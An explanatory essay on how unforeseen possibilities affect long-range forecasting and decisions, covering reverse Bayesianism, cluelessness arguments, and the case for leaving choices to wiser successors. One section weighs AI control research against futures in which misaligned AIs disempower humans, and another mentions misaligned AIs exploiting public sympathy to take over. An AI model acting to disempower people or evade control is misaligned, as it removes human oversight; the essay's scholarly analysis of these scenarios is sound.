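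Ord was estimating risks, so his figure of 1 in 30 covers only disasters. It leaves out the chance that some unimagined development will save humanity from the dangers he listed, and Deutsch would expect many such developments. An expected-value calculation that used 1 in 30 as the whole catch-all would therefore omit the good surprises.

The best defence of these guesses is that planners who refuse to make one usually make a worse one implicitly. If they prepare only for the risks they can name, they act as if all other risks had zero probability, which hardly anyone believes. Ord's 1 in 30 may be badly wrong, but it states the assumption openly, so other people can argue with it.

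### Making room for a new possibility

Someone who becomes aware of a new possibility needs a way to decide how much probability each old one should lose. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed keeping the ratios between the old probabilities the same. If *A* and *B* are old possibilities that can't both be true, *P*(*A*)/*P*(*B*) should be the same before and after.

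Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to a future in which people stay in charge and 0.4 to one in which machines take over. The forecaster then thinks of a third possibility, in which people and machines merge until the distinction no longer applies, and gives it 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the first two, which become 0.48 and 0.32 if their ratio stays at 3 to 2.

The forecaster has to get the 0.2 from somewhere other than reverse Bayesianism. But reverse Bayesianism does provide a way to make room for a catch-all in advance, which is to scale down the probabilities of the listed outcomes while keeping their ratios the same. The earlier example did this with three listed outcomes and a catch-all of 0.1.

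The rule reflects the idea that people should not change opinions unrelated to the new possibility. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone deciding whether to buy a flat or go on renting, who thinks noisy neighbours are twice as likely as quiet ones. The person then realises that the landlord might sell the rented flat. That matters to the decision, but it is no reason to change their mind about the neighbours.

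In their counterexamples, the new possibility does bear on the old ones. In one, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. Suppose you conclude that an affair is four times as likely as a warm friendship. Someone then suggests that they are planning a surprise party for you, which had not crossed your mind. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the odds at four to one. But a party would explain both the visit and the lie, and warm friends might well plan one together, so an affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship.

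Steele and Stefánsson find the same pattern in the history of physics. Before Einstein, physicists could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Once they learned of special relativity and accepted it, they became much more confident that it does not. A theory that none of them had thought of changed the relative probabilities of answers they had long been considering.

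A defender of the rule could split such an episode into two steps. The physicists first add relativity to their list without changing the old ratios, and then change the ratios in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing motivates the second step, because the physicists receive no further evidence after the first. The split would not help a forecaster anyway, because the rule would cover only the first step and the forecaster needs to know the final probabilities.

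Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same when the new possibility is irrelevant to comparing them, and they admit that this is close to true by definition. This condition is a serious restriction in forecasting the future of intelligence. A forecaster who scales all the known scenarios down evenly to make room for a catch-all assumes that whatever is missing has no bearing on which known scenario is most likely. The missing ideas that matter most probably do affect that comparison, which makes them more like relativity than like the landlord's decision to sell.

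### Planning for ideas one has not had

Steele and Stefánsson think people can still plan for new ideas. They propose a rule called Awareness Reflection, for cases where a person expects to become aware of more possibilities but expects nothing else to change. The person's current probability for something should then equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one.

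Their example is a trip to the beach. You give 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some other kind of weather that you can't bring to mind, which is mist. Suppose you were sure that you would lower your probability of sun to 0.3 once you thought of mist. Awareness Reflection requires you to lower it now. If you didn't, a bookmaker could charge you 40 pence today for a ticket that pays £1 if it is sunny, then buy it back for 30 pence after you had thought of mist, so you would lose 10 pence whatever the weather.

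The rule allows large changes of opinion. You might think you are equally likely to end up with 0.6 for sun and 0.2 for cloud, or with 0.2 for sun and 0.6 for cloud. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.4, so you satisfy Awareness Reflection even though you are certain to violate reverse Bayesianism.

Awareness Reflection is much harder to apply to the distant future. It requires you to know which probabilities you might come to hold and to trust the judgement of the person who will hold them. Steele and Stefánsson exclude cases where something other than greater awareness changes a person's beliefs, such as a mind-altering drug or an experience that transforms their outlook. Someone thinking about a future in which people merge with machines can't easily rule out such changes.

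They reason about the catch-all's value in a similar way. One of their examples is solar radiation management, which would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on anything near the scale needed to combat climate change, and most of the possible side effects are unknown. Suppose a minister thinks it would be better than doing nothing by 10 on average if one of the outcomes she can list occurs. She gives the catch-all a probability of 0.2 and decides against it. If she is maximising expected value, she must think it would be worse than doing nothing by more than 40 if something unlisted happened, because 0.8 × 10 and 0.2 × 40 are both 8.

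The example shows that someone can be cautious about the unconceived while still maximising expected value. But it gives no reason to choose −40 over −4 or +40. Steele and Stefánsson are mainly interested in whether a person's beliefs and preferences fit together, and those of two ministers with opposite views of the unknown could both do so. They do suggest that the minister could look for evidence in how the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies turned out.

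### Learning from past surprises

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin have developed this idea in several papers. In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (2013), they show that in the standard logical models of belief, a person can't believe that there are propositions they are unaware of. They argue that experience can still support this conclusion, because people who have often met things they hadn't considered, and have seen others miss things too, have good reason to expect that they are missing something now.

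Experience can also show whether surprises tend to be good or bad. Grant and Quiggin (2012) point out in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks alone will underestimate the losses from poorly understood projects. They illustrate this algebraically with a decision about a project that has a hidden hazard, but numbers make the point easier to see.

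Suppose a project would bring benefits of 10 and has a known hazard with a 50% chance of causing damage of 10. A regulator who knows only this will value the project at 5 and approve it. The regulator hasn't thought of a 40% chance that the hazard is of a worse kind, which is just as likely to strike but would cause damage of 60. Someone who knew this would value the project at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−20) = −5.

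A study costing 1 would reveal which kind of hazard it is. A regulator who commissioned the study and rejected the project after a bad result would gain 2 on average. But the regulator can't work that out. Given only the possibilities they have thought of, no result could change their decision, so the study looks like a waste of 1.

Grant and Quiggin consider a strict version of the precautionary principle, which excludes any plan open to unpleasant surprises if a secure alternative exists. The regulator would then reject the project without paying for the study, because bad news would leave them 1 unit worse off than doing nothing. Grant and Quiggin also propose a modified version that allows such a plan if it includes a fallback that limits the loss. The regulator can then commission the study, on the grounds that similar projects have brought unpleasant surprises before.

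On this approach the regulator learns from experience whether the catch-all's value is positive or negative, but not how probable the catch-all is. Grant and Quiggin say that this kind of reasoning gives no well-defined probability. Their later paper, *A preference model for choice subject to surprise* (2014), lets the chance of a surprise lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A plan that might have an unforeseen bad outcome ranks below the worst outcome the person can foresee. If every available plan is like that, as may well be true of plans for the far future, the person compares them as if the unforeseen outcome were only as bad as the worst foreseen one, so the choice again depends on the known possibilities.

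A planner could also use the record to estimate the average loss from unforeseen effects. If 8 of 20 comparable projects had such effects, and these lowered the value of the 8 by 15 on average, the planner could subtract 6 from the expected value of the next project. Builders can do this because their jobs are similar and few surprises cost more than the building. In a field where one surprise could outweigh all the earlier ones combined, subtracting an average based on eight cases gives little protection.

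People do not even agree whether technology's surprises have been mostly good or mostly bad. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a policymaker who sees a history of bad disruptions to nature and society, whereas Deutsch emphasizes the solutions that nobody expected. The answer also depends on when one does the counting. Early industrialists could see what coal did for production, but the greenhouse effect was beyond the science of their time, so a tally made in 1850 would have left out one of coal's largest harms.

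Grant and Quiggin's precautionary rules work only if there is a secure option. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that strict precaution forbids everything, including regulation and inaction, because every choice carries risk. Grant and Quiggin accept that this might happen without a secure option, but their regulator has one, since rejecting the project leaves things as they are. An equivalent is hard to find in decisions about the long-term future of intelligence. Building ever more capable machines may bring surprises that nobody can describe, but so may preventing everyone from building them for centuries, since that would be just as unprecedented.

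## The view that unawareness leaves long-range choices undecided

Someone deciding whether to speed up or slow down the development of ever more capable machines has no safe option to fall back on and must compare two unprecedented futures. Some philosophers and researchers think nobody has grounds for the comparison. They argue that nothing a person knows favours one estimate of the catch-all's value over another, even one with the opposite sign, so the long-run effects of the two choices give no reason to prefer either.

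### From complex cluelessness to unawareness

In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished an easy kind of ignorance about the long run from a hard kind. If you stop to help a stranger across the road, you slightly change the timing of other people's days, and over the generations this changes who is born. One of those people might be a tyrant, but you have no reason to think that's more likely if you help than if you walk on. Greaves thinks you can ignore such effects.

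She calls the hard kind complex cluelessness, where there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Giving money to prevent malaria is an example. The children who survive may grow up to make their country richer, or a larger population may strain its land and water. Parents who expect their children to live may also have fewer of them. These effects could outweigh the lives saved directly, and nobody has a good way to add them up.

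*Maximal Cluelessness* (Mogensen 2020) applies the maximality rule to this problem. The rule permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability the evidence allows. Suppose a malaria donation does 100 units of good in the near term, and the expected value of its later effects ranges from −1,000 to +1,000, depending on which of the allowed probabilities is used. Keeping the money then has a higher expected value than donating under some of these probabilities and a lower one under others, so the rule permits both. Mogensen concludes that many priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, are in tension with reasonable assumptions about choice under uncertainty.

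People can describe the effects they can't weigh in the malaria case, but the philosopher Joe Roussos's 2021 talk, *Unawareness for Longtermists*, deals with effects nobody can describe. Longtermists think that the effects of our actions on the far future are especially important morally, but they have probably never thought of the most significant ones. Adding a catch-all for unknown effects helps little if nobody can say what value to give it. This is much less of a problem for a charity that only aims to save lives over the next few years, because surprises in the distant future don't affect whether it succeeds.

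### A model with no single answer

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, turned this worry into a model and concluded that if the aim is the good of everyone, however distant, nobody has a reason to prefer one strategy over another.

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) divides the argument into three premises. The first is that a person is justified in choosing an act for the sake of everyone's good only if they expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value than the alternative. The second is that someone whose picture of the consequences is too coarse has no grounds for expecting this. The third is that everyone's picture is that coarse, because the consequences include whatever happens to any being who matters morally, anywhere and at any time. People can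 still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, since those reasons do not depend on adding up consequences across the universe.

The model starts with a list of hypotheses about the future, plus a catch-all. One hypothesis might be that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with people's) takes over. That description fits an enormous number of possible worlds, so the next step is to imagine more specific versions. In one, the superintelligence turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and in another, it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe.

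Each version then gets a value, but nobody knows how likely the versions are relative to each other. DiGiovanni therefore allows a set of probability assignments. One might give the paperclip version 0.8 and the other version 0.2, while a second might reverse them. If the paperclip version is worth 0 and the other is worth 10, the hypothesis has an expected value of 2 under the first assignment and 8 under the second. Repeating this for every hypothesis, including the catch-all, gives each strategy a set of expected values rather than a single one.

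On this view, one strategy is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every allowed probability. Suppose the advantage of strategy A over strategy B ranges from −3 to +9. Taking the midpoint, +3, would favour A, but DiGiovanni rejects this because he thinks any way of reducing the range to a single number brings back the arbitrary precision he was trying to avoid. A and B are then incomparable rather than equally good. If they were equally good, improving A by 0.1 would make it better than B. Here the same improvement only shifts the range to −2.9 to +9.1, so A and B remain incomparable.

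Incomparability has an odd consequence. Suppose you estimate that A is between 1 and 2 units better than doing nothing, while a third strategy, C, could be anywhere from 5 units worse to 5 units better. You should not choose to do nothing, because A is better. But you have no reason to choose A over C, even though you estimate that A is sure to be an improvement and C might be much worse than doing nothing.

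### Preventing AI from disempowering humanity

DiGiovanni tests the model on AI control, which many longtermists consider an obviously good idea. AI control is research into getting useful work from AI systems safely, even if the systems are working against their users. He assumes that most of its long-run effect comes from changing which of four futures comes about. The table gives his ranges for each future's value and for how much AI control changes its probability.

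| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue: AIs that have disempowered humans settle space | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent: fairly benevolent humans settle space | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent: fairly malevolent humans settle space | Whatever makes the changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Everything else | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The effect of the work is the sum, over all the futures, of the change in each future's probability multiplied by its value. Suppose the work makes the rogue future less likely by 2 percentage points. Of those, 1 point goes to the benevolent future, 0.1 to the malevolent future and 0.9 to everything else. Let the rogue future be worth 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2 and everything else 0. If the benevolent future is worth 2, the effect is −0.014 + 0.02 − 0.0002 = +0.0058, so the work does good. If the benevolent future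 is worth 0.2, the effect is −0.0122.

In this case, the work does neither good nor harm on balance when the benevolent future is worth 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue one. Someone could think that rule by benevolent humans would be clearly better than rule by AIs and still have to conclude that the work does harm, because only half the probability taken from the rogue future goes to the benevolent one.

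The work's effect on the probabilities can also change the sign. In this example, the rogue future is now worth 0, the benevolent one 0.6, the malevolent one −0.1 and everything else 0.5. If the work makes the rogue future half a percentage point less likely, its overall effect can be +0.0005. But AI companies with control measures might become complacent, which would make the rogue future half a percentage point more likely, at the expense of everything else. The effect would then be −0.0045.

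The work might also reduce the risk it targets but do harm elsewhere. Suppose it moves 0.2 percentage points of probability from the rogue future, now worth 0.1, to the benevolent one, worth 0.6. Expected value rises by 0.001. If four-fifths of that probability goes instead to everything else, worth −0.2, perhaps because the work contributes to a war with new weapons, expected value falls by about 0.0003.

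DiGiovanni uses the term "outcome robustness" for confidence that reaching a goal would be good, and "implementation robustness" for confidence that an act brings the goal closer without doing greater harm elsewhere. A strategy needs both, and he thinks AI control has neither.

He admits that he made the numbers up, and says this is the point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. But the example can show only that ranges this wide leave the matter undecided, not that the ranges should be this wide. A critic might insist, for instance, that a benevolent future must be worth at least three times as much as a rogue one, which would make the first case always positive. The critic would still have to answer the other two cases, where the benevolent future is at least six times as good and the work can still do harm.

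### Whether the rule is too strict

The EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, held a competition in August 2026 for critiques of the argument. It attracted 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). Two of the three prizewinning essays challenged either the rule that one strategy must be better under every allowed probability or what DiGiovanni infers from it.

Elliott Thornley's first-prize essay, listed in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), concerns acts that are not the best choice under any allowed probability. Suppose only two probabilities are allowed. Campaigning for a pause in AI development scores 10 under the first and 0 under the second, and working at a responsible AI company scores 0 and 10. Doing nothing scores 4 under both. Neither the campaign nor the job is better than doing nothing under both probabilities, so the rule seems to leave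 all three undecided. But tossing a coin to choose between the campaign and the job has an expected value of 5 under both, which is better than doing nothing. So at least one preference is justified, contrary to the claim that none are.

Jesse Clifton, one of the judges and the source of several of DiGiovanni's key points, called this a neat argument but did not change his mind. He doubts that people can tell which real acts are never the best choice. He also thinks that being the best choice under one probability is very weak support for an act that may be terrible under another, and he is reluctant to let it override other moral views. His reply limits how much Thornley's result can guide anyone, but it does not refute the counterexample.

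Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected that a single outlier can overturn a comparison. If 999 of 1,000 allowed probabilities strongly favour A and one slightly favours B, the rule treats the two as incomparable, just as it would if the split were even. Vinding suggested using degrees of preference instead. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If A ranges from 2 to 10 and B from 0 to 4, the measure is (6 − 2)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67 in favour of A. Clifton replied that this needs definite ranges, and that the edges of real ones are hopelessly fuzzy. But fuzzy edges are also a problem for the strict rule, because they make it hard to say whether a range includes any probability that favours B.

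The judges did not award a further prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry, and said that none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. The judges were Clifton, Mogensen and DiGiovanni himself, so their verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

### Whether unknown effects cancel out

Many people would rather keep the rule and narrow the ranges. The easiest way is to assume that the effects nobody has thought of are as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out. DiGiovanni attributes versions of this reply to William MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares. The assumption works in Greaves's example of the stranger at the roadside, because nothing links the unknown effects to one act rather than the other.

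DiGiovanni answers that when you discover one unknown effect, you learn something about the rest, which upsets the balance. Suppose you campaign for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be able to feel. Then you realise that public sympathy for AIs could make it easier for misaligned ones to take over. This is a reason to be less optimistic about the campaign, and perhaps also to expect more harm from the effects you still haven't thought of, though nobody knows how much more.

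A later imbalance doesn't show that the earlier balance was a mistake. If you know nothing about a coin that may be biased, it is reasonable to give heads a probability of 0.5 before the first toss. After seven heads in ten tosses, 0.5 is no longer reasonable, and Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.67. People thinking about the far future are like someone who has already seen some tosses, so they can't start from an even balance. They also have no equivalent of Laplace's rule, because nobody knows how discoveries about the far future relate to what remains undiscovered.

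One could also treat the known considerations as a fair sample of all considerations. If eight of the ten known ones favour an act, perhaps most of the unknown ones do too. Pollsters reason this way, but they choose people at random. The Good-Turing method for estimating unseen kinds needs an assumption similar to random sampling.

DiGiovanni lists several reasons to doubt that considerations come to mind at random. People who like taking action may more easily think of reasons for it, and cautious people may more easily think of ways it could go wrong. What occurs to anyone also depends on their interests, what they have read and whom they know. The size of the bias greatly affects what a count of considerations implies. If people are four times as likely to notice a favourable consideration as an unfavourable one, they would find eight favourable and two unfavourable when the full set was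 evenly split. If they are four times as likely to notice an unfavourable one, the same count would suggest a true ratio of sixteen to one in favour.

Researchers can sometimes measure such a bias, for instance by asking people with different temperaments to list considerations independently. That would show how those people differ, but not biases that everyone shares.

### Simple arguments and near-term lock-in

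Some people trust simple arguments more than complicated ones, because each extra step is another chance to go wrong. If each step has a 70% chance of being right, a five-step argument has about a 17% chance. The claim that economic growth will one day lead to a war between civilisations in space needs many more steps than the simple claim that growth makes people richer.

But complicated effects may far outnumber simple ones. Five one-step effects of equal size, each with a 70% chance of happening, have a combined weight of 3.5. Thirty five-step effects of the same size, each with a 17% chance, have a combined weight of about 5. The simple effects would still dominate if the complicated ones mostly cancelled out, but that requires assuming balance again.

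The philosophers David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen have suggested that people could choose by simple rules of thumb without explicitly comparing expected values. DiGiovanni replies that a rule can favour an act without explaining why the act would have better consequences. There has to be some reason to think that following the rule leads to better consequences. Doctors have such a reason to trust a rule of thumb when many patients have recovered under it, but nobody has seen the results of a rule for improving the next million years.

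A more promising reply is that people can foresee some of the events that will shape the far future, because they are close in time. Lock-in happens when some feature of the world becomes very hard to change, as it would if humanity died out or a superintelligence permanently fixed its own goals. Someone who can influence a lock-in in the next few decades doesn't have to predict everything that happens afterwards.

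Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models strategies of this kind, which are meant to bring about a better state of the world that lasts. His main example is reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe. He estimates that $1 million would buy about 20,000 hours of work, or about two trillionths of all the work humanity could do in a thousand years. On that basis, he assumes the money would raise the chance of reaching the better state by two in a hundred trillion. For people who maximise expected value, the case for such strategies looks robust, though on some plausible views it depends on tiny chances of astronomical gains.

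Tarsney notes that the change in probability could be negative, but that nobody would consider the strategy unless they judged it positive. DiGiovanni disputes that judgement. The complacent AI companies and the war with new weapons are both examples of how an attempt to influence a near-term lock-in might do harm.

Knowing exactly how the probabilities would change might not settle the choice either. Suppose a policy is certain to move ten percentage points of probability from the rogue future to the benevolent one and one point to the malevolent one. If the rogue, benevolent and malevolent futures are worth 0.3, 0.35 and −0.5, the policy changes expected value by 0.005 − 0.008 = −0.003. If the benevolent future is worth 1 instead, the change is +0.062. Both sets of values are within DiGiovanni's ranges.

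The reply about lock-in is much stronger for someone with a narrower aim, such as making sure people still have a say in how the world works in a hundred years. That person doesn't need to know whether the universe would be better off under humans or AIs. They only need to know how to keep people involved, which is a difficult question, but one about institutions and machines that researchers can study now.

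### Whether unawareness is just missing information

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill reply that unawareness is much like any other lack of information. Thinking of a new possibility can change the expected value of an act, just as learning a new fact can. But someone who chose sensibly with the information they had was not irrational just because they later learned more. Greaves and MacAskill suggest using a catch-all for the possibilities no one has thought of and otherwise choosing as usual.

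Greaves and MacAskill's own example shows how badly sensible choices might turn out. They imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages who had not thought of the benefits of science and therefore tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. Greaves and MacAskill think people today may be in a similar position. They defend such choices as rational but do not predict that the choices will do good.

They also doubt that the ranges are as wide as their critics think. They think no reasonable set of probabilities includes one under which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this view greatly understates how easily such efforts could do more harm than good.

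His main answer is that a person facing ordinary uncertainty can say which outcomes they are trading off. A patient waiting for a test result can compare treatments for each possible result. Someone who has not thought of an outcome has nothing to compare, so any single value they give it is arbitrary.

Other critics call unawareness "determinative" when the unknown possibilities determine whether an act is good or bad overall. When you choose a present for an old friend, you are unaware of countless things, but they hardly ever turn a good present into a bad one. If you are deciding whether to cool the Earth with particles in the stratosphere, and your aim is to improve the far future, the result may depend on effects nobody has worked out, such as those on wars, ecosystems and the technologies that later generations adopt. The record of technology's unforeseen harms is a reason to be pessimistic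 about the unknown effects. But people may also find it easier to think of reasons for leaving things alone, in which case the considerations they know of make the act look worse than it is. Greaves and MacAskill do not explain how someone should weigh these reasons when assigning a value to the catch-all.

These critics accept that a discovery could settle such choices. Suppose scientists found that civilisations that would do more harm than good nearly always die out before they industrialise. Humanity's survival past that point would then be evidence that its future is worth protecting. No one has found anything like this, but the example shows that people can sometimes learn something about the value of the catch-all without listing what it contains.

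The AI researcher Richard Ngo raises a different objection, that people never have a complete list of outcomes, even when they change jobs or move house, yet nobody thinks they are clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni answers that a picture of the outcomes is too coarse when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This test is reasonable but hard to apply. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (Buhler, 2026) starts from an idealised case in which pressing a button would certainly cause a catastrophe, then gradually adds uncertainty and ways for a good deed to backfire. Somewhere between that case and real decisions, the preference for not causing the catastrophe is supposed to become arbitrary. Buhler does not dispute the argument's main conclusion, but thinks its empirical premise may be weak if nobody can find the point where this happens.

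### Unawareness as unfinished computation

In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) proposes that people often have all the facts they need but haven't worked out what follows from them. Suppose you know that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days in bad factory farms for each calorie they provide. You may still be surprised when someone points out that campaigning against beef could increase suffering. A perfect reasoner would already have drawn this conclusion, but people have limited time to think.

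If unawareness is unfinished thinking, you should be able to estimate how much difference finishing it would make. Let *v* be your current estimate of how much better one act is than another. As you think further, *v* will move up and down. West assumes that a rational person can't predict which way it will move, for much the same reason as in Steele and Stefánsson's beach example.

Let *R* be the expected squared difference between the current estimate and the one you would reach after unlimited thought. Because nobody can predict the direction of any change in the estimate, *R* is also the sum of the expected squares of the separate changes. Cantelli's inequality then implies that the chance of further thought reversing the ranking is at most 1/(1 + *v*²/*R*).

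If *v* is 2 and *R* is 1, the bound is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If *R* is 4, the bound rises to 0.5. With the same *v*, *R* would have to be about 0.21 for the bound to be 0.05. The bound is cautious because it holds for a distribution of any shape. If the final estimate followed a bell curve around the current one, the chance of a reversal would be about 0.02 with *R* at 1 and about 0.16 with *R* at 4.

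The hard part is estimating *R*, which West does by looking at how much past considerations moved the estimate. Suppose the squares of the last three movements were 4, 2 and 1. If the pattern of halving continues, the remaining squares will be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which sum to 1. If a large surprise comes instead, *R* should go up, so thinking more can make a person less certain.

Chess engines do something similar. Stockfish, a leading engine, searches for longer when the move it ranks best keeps changing. In one of West's examples, it switches from a knight move to a bishop move in the sixteenth round of its search, switches back in the eighteenth, and stops after the twentieth, when the knight move has ranked best for three rounds. A commenter, Pedro Afonso, objects that engines can rely on their rules because they have been trained on a huge number of games, and that they can fail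 badly in unfamiliar positions. West replies that the inequality holds regardless, but agrees that some scepticism about estimates of *R* is warranted.

The bound is informative only if the movements get smaller. If each new consideration moves the estimate as much as the last, *R* has no limit and the bound rises to 1. West claims that people usually think first of the considerations they judge to be largest. Someone choosing between two AI safety projects will ask how soon each could finish long before asking which one their friend Bob would find cooler. If Bob later becomes an influential politician, his opinion may turn out to have mattered most, but nothing the person knew made that likely.

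If the claim is right, people who have thought hard about a question should rarely discover late that facts they already had reverse their conclusion. West admits that a convincing data set is hard to assemble, and relies partly on his impression that the best examples of reversals involve facts nobody knew at the time. Natural selection is an awkward case for the claim. Breeders had long known that offspring vary and inherit traits, and Malthus had published his argument about population in 1798, yet most naturalists missed the idea until Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace presented it in 1858. Thomas Huxley thought he had been extremely stupid not to think of it. Darwin and Wallace had also gathered many new observations, so the case isn't a clear counterexample, but such an important idea should have come much earlier if people tend to think of the most important ideas first.

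DiGiovanni would also object to West's claim that we clearly know *v*, because on DiGiovanni's view there is no single estimate to put into the formula. If the advantage of one act over another could be anything from −3 to +9, the result of the inequality depends on which value we use, and for negative values the other act ranks higher to begin with. The bound therefore gives a sceptic no reason to accept best guesses, though it can reassure people who already accept them.

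The formula also covers only ideas that people could reach by thinking about what they already know. West accepts this and treats everything else as ordinary uncertainty about the world. But much of what makes the future of intelligence hard to foresee depends on facts that nobody has discovered yet, and some of it may be beyond what human minds can conceive. The detective of 1925 might have correctly concluded that more thought was unlikely to change his mind, even though his list didn't include DNA fingerprinting.

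## The view that the question should be left to wiser successors

People who want to leave the long-term future to wiser successors would keep options open, avoid steps that nobody can undo, and make later people better at noticing what everyone has missed so far. They hope to do on a larger scale what some detectives did in the 1970s by keeping bloodstained clothes after trials. Those detectives had no idea that DNA tests would be invented, but their successors have used the stains to solve old murders.

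### Crucial considerations and building capacity

The case for this view starts from the fact that further thought often reverses a conclusion. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a hiker who uses a map and compass to work out the best route and how much drinking water to pour away to lighten the load. The hiker then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes the careful planning worthless because the needle could be pointing anywhere.

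Bostrom uses the term "deliberation ladder" for a series of crucial considerations that point in opposite directions. One of his examples is whether to fund nanotechnology. It could bring better medicine and clean energy, so we should fund it. But it could also lead to terrible weapons, so we shouldn't. But if someone will develop it anyway, it would be better for responsible people to do so first. If they are already ahead, more funding would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers. But perhaps nobody will prepare seriously until a big project is under way, in which case it should start as soon as possible. Bostrom adds several more steps and sees no reason to think the ladder ends where he stopped.

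People rarely meet such ladders in private life, because billions of others have tried to stay healthy and raise families, and everyone can learn from their results. But nobody has had feedback on attempts to make the next billion years go well.

When a chess program can't calculate to the end of a game, it looks some moves ahead and scores the position by features such as the number of pieces left and the safety of the king. Bostrom looks for similar features of a civilisation that are easy to recognise and very likely to be good. His tentative list includes wisdom, international peace and cooperation, and faster progress in some technologies than in others. He found it very difficult to tell whether faster economic growth would be good. The list has much weaker support than a chess program's scoring, which chess masters based on long experience of finished games.

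Bostrom advises people to avoid rash acts, especially irrevocable ones, and to put more work into finding missing considerations. He also advises them to change their plans less than each new argument seems to warrant, since another may soon come along. Finally, he recommends building up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, by which he means the tendency to use power well more than power itself. He admits that he has no clear answer, and that a further crucial consideration could show that even building this capacity was a mistake.

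### What an open option is worth

Option value is the extra value of being able to decide later, when you know more. Suppose an irreversible step is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8. Taking it now has an expected value of 1. If people wait until they know which it is, they will take it only in the good case, so the expected value rises to 5. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces the expected value by more than 4.

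Someone who has missed some of the possibilities can't do this calculation. They are like Grant and Quiggin's regulator, who could not justify paying for a study because no result the regulator could think of would change the decision. The argument for waiting then has to rest on experience, which suggests that people who keep thinking tend to find something important.

The essayist Brian Tomasik suggests a rough way of using that experience. In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), he describes a boy called Andrew who sees people giving blood and dislikes the look of the needles, which counts as −1. Andrew later learns that giving blood saves lives (+3). He then decides that longer lives in rich countries harm the environment (−5) and wild animals (−2), but later comes to think that wild animals suffer so much that it is better to have fewer of them (+10). Finally, he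 realises that giving blood takes time (−1). He changes his mind three times about whether giving blood is good overall.

The five later considerations average 1, which weakly suggests that the next one will favour giving blood. Andrew can't be confident even about the sign, because the standard error, a measure of how far off the average could easily be, is 2.6. With 100 equally scattered considerations, it would be about 0.6. A successor who inherits a long record of other people's thinking would therefore be better placed to judge what is still missing. This assumes that later considerations resemble earlier ones. Tomasik accepts that they might instead keep getting bigger, and quotes Magnus Vinding's warning that they may depend on one another in complicated ways.

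### The altruists of 1800 and of the Middle Ages

Tomasik compares directly tackling the hardest questions about the future to Socrates trying to determine whether the Higgs boson exists, a question physicists answered in 2012. Socrates would not have known where to begin, but he could have encouraged people to think about intellectual questions in general, which would have helped eventually.

Tomasik also gives the example of someone in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible. This person knows nothing of computation, game theory or most of modern biology and economics. If they tried to pick the single issue that would matter most centuries later, they would almost certainly be wrong. But they might have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection and institutions that help people cooperate would be important. Tomasik thinks promoting these may have been close to the best thing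 they could do, and may be among the best things people can do now. He leaves out technology and economic growth because it is unclear whether their benefits outweigh the dangers they hasten.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) gives a less encouraging example, a medieval altruist who overlooks science and might spread Christianity by force. Like the altruist of 1800, this person doesn't know what will turn out to matter. Tomasik could identify peace and reflection as good guesses because he knows what happened after 1800. Advice to promote wisdom might not have helped the medieval altruist, since a sincere believer would have thought that converting people was the way to make them wise.

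The advice to avoid irrevocable acts would have helped more. The medieval altruist could have rejected holy war without foreseeing science, because killing or silencing unbelievers removes the people most likely to point out a mistake. Preaching would have left them free to disagree. On this reading, the priority is to protect people's ability to correct errors, which takes less foresight than deciding what wisdom is.

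Peace is not a safe guide on its own either. Someone who put peace first in 1861 might have let the Confederacy secede, leaving about three and a half million people there enslaved.

### Objections and replies

Critics point out that the altruist of 1800 succeeds only on a small scale. The example covers two centuries on one planet, and we understand why peace helped. People who are not at war can trade, study and raise their children. The value of the far future may depend on things with no precedent, such as how machines settle other stars or whether beings nobody has imagined can suffer. This is one reason DiGiovanni's formal model leaves capacity building as undecided as everything else.

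Defenders can reply that weak evidence from history is better than none, but such evidence settles a choice only if it outweighs every other relevant consideration, and in DiGiovanni's model the range of possible effects is too wide for that. The historical evidence is much more useful for a narrower aim on the same scale as the example, such as helping people in 2200 govern themselves.

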